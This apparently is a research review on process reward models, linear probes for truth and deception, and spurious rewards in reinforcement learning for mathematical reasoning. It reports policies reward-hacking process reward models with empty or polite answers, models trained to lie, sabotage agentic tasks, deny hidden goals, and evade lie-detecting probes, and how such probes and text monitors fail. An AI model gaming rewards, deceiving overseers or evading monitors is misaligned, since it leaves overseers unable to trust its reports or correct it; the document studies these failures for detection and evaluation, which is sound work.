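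They had more success with a simpler reward. Their process reward model writes out its reasoning about each step and then gives a verdict on the whole answer. They trained the policy on that verdict, along with checks on the answer's format, and left the step judgements out of the reward. The policy averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the true answers. The step judgements apparently still helped the reward model reach a better verdict.

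### When an answer without errors is worthless

Some failures do come from what the score measures. After step 270, the policy that Cheng and colleagues trained began to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, and the process reward model scores only the text so far, so the score doesn't depend on whether a solution follows.

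Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small language model on AIME problems, and one of their reward signals was the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had released, which is among the better public models at finding errors. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The score was correct as a check for errors, but it was a mistake to treat the absence of errors as progress toward a solution.

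The other signal was a process reward model that estimates the chance of success. Its score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. An accurate estimate would have stayed low, so the model failed to predict success. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. An easier set might have produced a less extreme result.

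Tiwari and colleagues also searched for meaningless additions that would raise the scores process reward models gave to flawed solutions. The smallest model was highly vulnerable to this attack, a larger one from the same family was much less so, and the error-finding model resisted it. This resistance evidently didn't protect the error-finding model from a policy that avoided mathematics altogether.

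A learned signal can fail under training even when the theory of what it measures is correct. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained an agent to carry out household tasks in a text game and explicitly defined the process reward as a Q-value, the expected future reward after an action. In one run, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the process reward kept rising. Choudhury had fitted the Q-values to the behaviour of an earlier policy, and they became less reliable as the new policy moved away from it. An ensemble of reward models did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. When Choudhury instead retrained the reward model on each new policy, the success rate rose from 65% to 88% over three rounds.

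How quickly a policy exploits a process reward model also depends on something besides what the model is meant to measure. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one model on human labels and another, without labels, on a language model's judgements of where the first error was. Both were meant to measure step correctness, and both used the minimum rule in training. With one 7-billion-parameter policy, the model trained on human labels led to collapse in fewer than 50 iterations, while the other lasted the whole run. With a different policy, both eventually failed. The researchers haven't established why the model trained without labels was more robust.

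### Rewarding progress

If the score is really a chance of success, developers can use it as one. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that the chance of success is more useful than step correctness for searching among partial solutions and for assigning credit in training. A wrong or repetitive step may help a model reach the answer, and a correct step may bring it no closer. But they don't recommend using the chance of success itself as the policy's reward at each step.

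The chance of success describes the whole solution so far, and reading it as a grade for the latest step can reward useless steps. Suppose a strong model can solve a problem 95% of the time. A step that merely restates the question leaves that chance unchanged, so it scores 0.95, while a useful step that raises the chance to 97% scores only 0.97. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on scores of this kind from strong models, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. The misreading caused this failure, much as in the example by Marklund and colleagues, where an agent rewarded with the value of its state stayed in a valuable state.

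Their alternative is to reward *progress*, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. This change is the step's advantage. The restatement then gets no reward. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are summed over a whole solution, so extra steps cannot inflate the total.

Counting progress also changes which partial solutions a search keeps. Suppose the latest step in one solution lowered the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and the latest step in another raised it from 0.20 to 0.40. A search that compares only the current chances keeps the first. Adding each change to the current chance with equal weight gives scores of 0.50 and 0.60, so the search keeps the second.

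Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a separate model, the *prover*. If the prover were the policy itself, the extra reward would add nothing to the training update, because a standard policy-gradient method already computes the policy's own advantages. The prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to strengthen it is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them works, which raises the chance of success from q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. For a step that raises q from 0.05 to 0.15, the measured progress is 0.10 with one attempt and 0.29 with four. With 100 attempts it is less than 0.01, because the prover nearly always succeeds both before and after the step.

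They trained *process advantage verifiers* to predict this progress and combined them with a prediction of the final outcome. In search, this was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete answers with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policy needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2%. A prover weaker than the policy sometimes worked best, which is easier to explain if the prover serves to distinguish between steps than if it serves to certify them.

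Choudhury's results support the idea only in part. A process reward model trained to compare actions from the same state, as an advantage does, worked no better than one trained on absolute Q-values, possibly because few states had enough recorded actions to compare. But when training data were scarce, mixing in the advantage under a reference policy made learning much more stable.

Measuring progress is no substitute for checking correctness when someone, such as a teacher marking homework, wants to find where an argument goes wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes correctness as a judgement about the steps already taken and value as a prediction about what will follow. Wu and colleagues combined the two by training one model on human labels and another on continuations, then multiplying their scores. Selecting answers by the product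 worked better than using either score alone for all three answer generators, and the product raised F1 on ProcessBench from 57.5 to 63.0. The continuation model was poor at finding errors by itself, but it evidently added information that the human labels had not supplied.

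## Truth and deception probes

A process reward model scores text that a model has already written. A probe reads the activations behind the text, so it might detect when a model states something that it represents internally as false. Researchers hope that truth corresponds to a direction in the activations. A linear probe could then find that direction, and people could use it to check answers they can't verify themselves. Some probes have been very good at flagging deception, even by agents that secretly sabotage their tasks. But when researchers separated truth from the things that usually accompany it, many probes turned out to track something other than truth.

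### Searching for truth without labels

Nobody can label statements whose truth they don't know, which is part of what makes it hard to elicit a model's latent knowledge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺, which answers yes, and x⁻, which answers no. After an adjustment meant to hide which statement contains which word, a linear probe gives each one a probability p of being true. Training lowers

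[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5, which would add 0.25 per question to the loss.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models with prompts full of wrong answers. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model. CCS seemed to detect knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output was false.

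The loss, however, doesn't mention truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose h is 1 for questions that end with the word "Shed" and 0 for those that end with "Banana". A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.

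The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added one of the two words at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. The probes that did this differed from the rest only in their random starting values, as in the underspecified problems that D'Amour and colleagues studied. In a less artificial version, the prompt gave a character's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

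CCS probably worked on the original datasets because truth was the most prominent difference left between the paired statements. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis of a simpler method that finds the main direction of variation in the pairs and has no consistency requirement. It was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The success of CCS therefore seems to have depended more on the paired statements than on the logic behind its loss function.

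In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on simple statements and their negations. The probes reached a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. Most had learned to detect the negation, which the adjustment had failed to hide.

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on statements about several topics labeled true or false, but these probes failed on negated statements. They were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from training, but 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. A probe might detect whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" instead of whether it is true.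 People can't remove every such alternative from the data because they can label only statements whose truth they know.

### The ally and the rival

In Jayabahu's game, a model is supposed to tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. This reduces the ambiguity to four cases.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
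| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns match for an ally, so a probe fitted only on ally conversations could be measuring either the secret bit or the required answer. With a rival, the required answer is the opposite of the secret bit. If the probe ranks a random 1 above a random 0 with probability *a* when the labels are secret bits, it does so with probability 1 − *a* when the labels are required answers. Its two AUROCs on rival conversations therefore add up to one, whatever the model has learned.

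Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. Each prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting which letter came next. Over three training runs, the probe fitted on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there. The ally-fitted probe was tracking the answer the task called for, with an AUROC of 0.994. Anyone who took it for a truth probe might conclude from its low score on the true bit that training had taught the model to hide or discard the truth.

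An ally-fitted probe doesn't always reverse. Two other models learned to give the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes still ranked the true bit fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The ally data can't show whether a probe will reverse, so checking this requires rival conversations.

Jayabahu states the limits of the remedy of fitting on both roles. It requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. And the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything the model had worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe couldn't read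 the bit at any layer up to and including layer 16, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated it, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model lied reliably in the harder version.

A probe can also recover information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster who predicts stock prices well by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle neither believes these forecasts nor trades on them. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The probe's perfect score therefore shows that the information was available, but doesn't show that the model used it to choose its answer.

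Comparisons between prompts or models can also go wrong when researchers fit a new probe for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about how to treat the rival. Probes refitted on each version's ally conversations had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the truth, as though some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, fitted on a reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 versions, so most of the apparent change came from refitting the probe. On one version, both the refitted and frozen probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

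Freezing a probe does not always work. Mixed probes fitted on the game with a stated bit and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on the version with the queues, where refitted probes reached 1.000.

### An alarm that benefits from a misreading

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) tested probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B. The main training set contained no deception. It paired true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth, with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The probe learned to tell which instruction preceded a statement. The researchers then applied it to responses in which the model played characters with a reason to lie, concealed insider trading from its manager, or deliberately failed test questions. Its AUROC for separating deceptive from honest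 responses ranged from 0.964 to 0.999.

They also set a threshold that only 1% of responses to ordinary requests exceeded, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at that threshold. This is impressive for such simple training data, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues attribute part of the result to a flaw. The probe also gave high scores to honest responses in these scenarios, often above the threshold, probably because it responds to situations where deception is relevant as well as to deception itself. In one example, an employee who had exaggerated their role in a project confessed to the manager, and the confession scored as high as the highest-scoring ordinary responses.

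Ordinary requests rarely involve deception, so a probe that responds to the subject of deception can catch lies without raising many false alarms. The same tendency would be a serious flaw in an investigation of possible misconduct, where honest and dishonest answers both concern deception. A high score is therefore better evidence that a conversation deserves a closer look than that the answer is a lie.

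Even for screening, a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a reviewer will see about ten false alarms for every real case. The threshold was also fragile. With activations taken two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the insider trading, although it still ranked deceptive responses above honest ones fairly well. GPT-4o, reading the full transcripts, did about as well as the probe, because most of the deception was obvious from the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that probes are promising but not yet a robust defence.

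Training on instructed lies may also limit which lies a probe can detect. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies detected the instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. When probes were trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones, the best AUROC was 0.918. Instructed lies are much easier to collect, but they are worse training data for detecting the lies that matter in deployment.

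### Testing lie detectors on role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 such characters or the ordinary assistant. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts as an ordinary assistant. This definition suits a company that wants to warn users about false content. A company looking for models that mislead their own developers might not count a role the user requested as deception.

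Most probes did well when each response followed the prompt that had produced it. But every false response followed a character prompt and every true one followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting the type of prompt rather than falsehood. The researchers therefore placed both responses after the same character prompt.

They also built three tests in which truth and a suspected substitute for it point in opposite directions. In the first, earlier examples make the false answer more *likely*. In the second, a character privately *believes* the false answer. In the third, the false answer *complies* with an instruction and the true one doesn't. For example, when the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]". The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

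| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood test | Belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
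| The researchers' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the compliant false answer above the disobedient true one. The exception scored 0.956, but it ran backwards on the original prompts. The training pairs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used suggest one way this can happen. A true statement obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to be dishonest, so a probe trained on such pairs may learn to treat disobedience as deception. (The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, which should weaken the link.)

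But compliance can't explain everything. With the same character prompt, the true response also goes against the instruction, yet two of the probes in the table lost almost no accuracy. They seem to detect something that is closer to truth but can be overridden by a direct conflict with an instruction.

The new probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because its training set included questions the model was told to answer wrongly, with each answer labelled as true or false. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because the training set contained no role-play. But passing the three tests does not guarantee that a probe measures what it is meant to. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 with the same character prompt, so it must have been tracking some other, unidentified substitute.

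### One probe for each kind of deception

Another response to these failures is to stop looking for a universal detector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on instruction pairs, varying the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, the wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the lie is about.

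They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| General instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, with AUROC rising from 0.374 to 0.697. In one example, the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answers a damaging question about the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged the true answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe flags honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That explanation fits the compliance results of von Klinski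 and colleagues and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the general probe measures intent to deceive.

A developer should expect a score below 0.797, because when the best of 16 probes is picked after seeing the results, part of its score is luck. Two other tests show that some of the gain is real. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. On synthetic examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three in only eight. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and several other kinds gave very similar scores, so the 16 probes may measure only a handful of distinct signals. Specialised probes help most when developers know which kind of deception they are worried about, but developers still need to test the probe on examples of that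 kind.

Truth probes may miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a probe that measured truth perfectly would not flag them.

### Probes that beat text monitors

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained one general probe instead of specialised ones, using 163,016 transcripts, half containing a false statement, from 28 sources. The probe targets only *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false, which avoids the problem of defining deception. Nearly all the training examples of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript or a well-known fact, so people and other models can label them without guessing at the model's beliefs.

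The researchers then tested the probes on agents that carried out an ordinary task and sometimes had instructions to complete a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared each probe's score after the answer "No" with its score after "Yes". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, and 0.980 on a similar set called BashArena. The best language-model monitors, which read the agents' actions as text, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

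These seemingly small differences can matter more at the low false-positive rates where an alarm operates. At a rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the strongest outside monitor. The probe also cost far less to run. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt. The agent's activations can carry information from its instructions, so a probe might succeed by detecting that a side task exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because the steps before an agent began its side task counted as innocent, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those too. The probe might still be detecting that the agent is now working on the side task, rather than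 that "No" is a lie. This difference hardly matters for stopping sabotage, but it would matter if someone reused the probe to decide whether to believe the agent's account of its work.

The results also depend on how the question is worded. Asking about unrequested actions gave too many false alarms on BashArena's long episodes, so the researchers asked about a "hidden side task" instead, which requires some idea of what to look for. In both tests, the models had no incentive to evade the probe. Training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe without making it honest, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to do this.

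### The same denial, true or false

A strong test of what a probe measures is to compare a lie with an honest statement in the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) used a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Most of the lies are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. The researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest.

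The researchers had built one set of detectors by comparing a model's activations when it played honest and deceptive characters. On the identical replies from Llama, the main detectors in this set did no better than random directions. The researchers built another detector using questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. This detector measures whether the model knows the answer, so it identifies a lie only when the model denies knowing it.

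Models with hidden goals allow a similar test. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated detectors on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that they deny. Probes that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with seven of Cooney's models and one of their own. They tested whether a probe could distinguish each model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The only falsehoods used in training were visible in the transcript, but the probe could evidently detect some that weren't. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can track what a model believes.

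A much simpler signal worked about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this signal and 0.908 for the probe. So the probe may detect much the same information that affects how likely a model is to admit a lie.

For the model with an AUROC of 0.63, Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label was wrong rather than the probe, because the model didn't believe it had the goal in that context. They support this with a separate method for interpreting activations, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a low score could mean either that the probe failed or that the model lacked the belief. Researchers need independent evidence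 of the belief before they can count the result for or against the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. When enterprise customers asked about a hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a 2% false-positive rate. It caught only 2% when free users asked, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would therefore find no sign of deception, even though the model still steers enterprise customers.

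## Random rewards that improve mathematical reasoning

Reward models, critics and probes are networks, so it takes work to find out what their scores measure. In mathematics, a simple program can check a final answer against the known one. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses this check as the reward, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the natural assumption that RLVR works by teaching the model which answers are correct. It replaced the check with worse and worse rewards, the last of which was random. One popular model improved nearly as much with the random reward as with the check.

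Even a genuine check can reward bad reasoning. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that a random guess on a four-option question earns the reward a quarter of the time.

### Gains without correct answers

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

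| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches that most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

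Unlike the random reward, which carries no useful information, the wrong-answer reward may carry some, because many wrong answers are close to the right one and follow from mostly sound reasoning.

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards, and the two OLMo models gained significantly only from correct ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

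### How a group of answers becomes an update

Training used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers with one another instead of using a critic. The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each problem. Every token in an answer got the same advantage A, which was the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes correct answers more likely when the rewards come from checking the answers. If coin flips set the rewards instead, each answer has an expected advantage of zero, because every answer has the same chance of a reward and the advantages in a group always add up to zero. This holds however biased the coin is.

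The expected update is then also zero. If ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, the update without clipping is A · ∇ρ. The coin ignores the text, so

E[A · ∇ρ] = E[A] · E[∇ρ] = 0.

When most of a model's answers are correct, most of the answers that random rewards reinforce are correct, but so are most of those they penalise, and the two effects cancel on average. The high share of correct answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help. Individual updates still change the model, but in random directions.

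### Clipping in favour of likely answers

Like PPO, GRPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates and limits how far they can change a token's probability. It maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A],

where *clip* holds ρ between the two limits, and ε was 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer raises it further, but a negative one still lowers it. The reverse happens after a fall of more than 20%.

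| Ratio ρ | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average effect of a random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls probabilities back toward their earlier values, but it doesn't affect all tokens equally. If a token's earlier probability was 2%, clipping pulls it down once it passes 2.4%. A token that was at 85% would have to pass 102%, which is impossible, so clipping can only pull it up. Shao and colleagues argue that this is how random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025 but gave this clipping bias as the explanation in a 2026 revision.

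During training with random rewards, the model began to write Python code more often to work through problems, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The share with code eventually reached 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

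The evidence that clipping causes the gain is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned it off, random rewards produced no improvement on average, though some runs did well by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* with a different prompt but otherwise the same settings. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

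Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't settle whether clipping matters, because the larger part averages out over many steps while any bias from clipping accumulates. A steady bias one seventeenth the size of each random step would overtake a random walk after about 300 steps (17² = 289). The successful runs without clipping are stronger evidence. They show that the gain doesn't require clipping, although clipping may still contribute to it.

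### Lower entropy

Another explanation is that training makes the model give its most likely answers more often. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and some methods improve mathematical scores by lowering it directly. If a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time and then learns to always give its most common answer, its accuracy on that problem rises to 100%. On a problem where its most common answer is wrong, the same change reduces its accuracy to zero.

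Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and that accuracy could improve either way. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems with clipping, accuracy fluctuated but improved little as entropy fell. Lower entropy therefore can't explain the gains by itself.

They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of 16 answers with *n* correct, a proper check gives the correct answers a total of n(16 − n)/16 in reward above the group's average. This total is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A random reward gives correct answers no advantage on average, so the average loss is the whole total, which is smaller when 14 answers are correct. The loss also varies less in that case. This explains why strong models train more smoothly with random rewards, but not why their scores rise.

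### Memorised questions

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data may have included the MATH-500 test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each question. It completed the question word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

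Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and trained the Qwen model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, while rewarding only incorrect answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall MATH-500 answers rather than reason better. The recall test is strong evidence that the benchmark leaked, but the arithmetic test is weaker evidence that leakage explains the whole gain, because a habit that helps with varied competition problems might not help with long calculations.

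In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the network. As training with wrong-answer rewards went on, the Qwen model assigned more probability to MATH-500 answers but less to the full text of question and answer. Llama and OLMo models assigned less to both. Yan and colleagues traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20. Restoring the original weights in part of those layers lowered accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, but did not affect accuracy on LiveMathBench.

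A more selective test used a probe to flag prompts that seemed to trigger recall, and halved the activity of 50 neurons for those prompts only. With this change, the model got 19 wrong out of 128 MATH-500 questions that it had answered correctly only after training. The probe flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

Memory therefore seems to have contributed, but 109 of the 128 new successes remained despite the intervention, perhaps partly because it was mild. The researchers also counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better reasoning would produce the same pattern, so by using this label they assumed part of what they wanted to show.

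### A low starting score

Some of the gain may come from a starting score that understated the model's ability. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual prompt with meaningless Latin placeholder text, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, only two points below its score after training with random rewards. Other meaningless prompts didn't always help, so this one may have been unusually good. But making the untrained model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python also raised its score, to 64.4%.

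Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with the chat template, the standard formatting around a question, which greatly lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score to its level without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt, which requires no training.

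Chen and colleagues describe a stronger objection from Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Oertell's study used a learning rate one fifth as large, shorter answers and different training problems, so it doesn't directly contradict the original result, but it does show that the gain depends on the settings as well as the model.

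### Abilities that training brings out

Leaked questions can't explain gains on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains when they trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 (versions saved at different points in its original training) on new arithmetic word problems, using either correct or random rewards.

| Checkpoint | Stage | Mean gain with correct rewards (points) | Mean gain with random rewards (points) |
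|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Dormant | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | Receptive | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of mid-training, on more specialised data | Self-improving | Large | 26.8 |

Mao and colleagues call the last stage "autodidactic", though it is less stable than that name implies. Four of the eight random-reward runs at that checkpoint produced most of the gain, rising from 13.5% accuracy to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

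Mao and colleagues use *reachability* to mean the performance a model can attain from its current state with a given kind and amount of training. Researchers can use random rewards to measure how much of that performance a model can attain without being told which answers are correct.

To test whether the difference came from the model or from the answers it wrote, the researchers trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. On answers from the end of pretraining, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers from mid-training, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The gains therefore depended on both the quality of the answers and the state of the model learning from them. The account by Chen and colleagues leaves out the model's state.

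In another experiment, random tokens replaced the problems. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics, so the model must have become better at using abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be shallow. For example, the model may have learned to produce answers more reliably.

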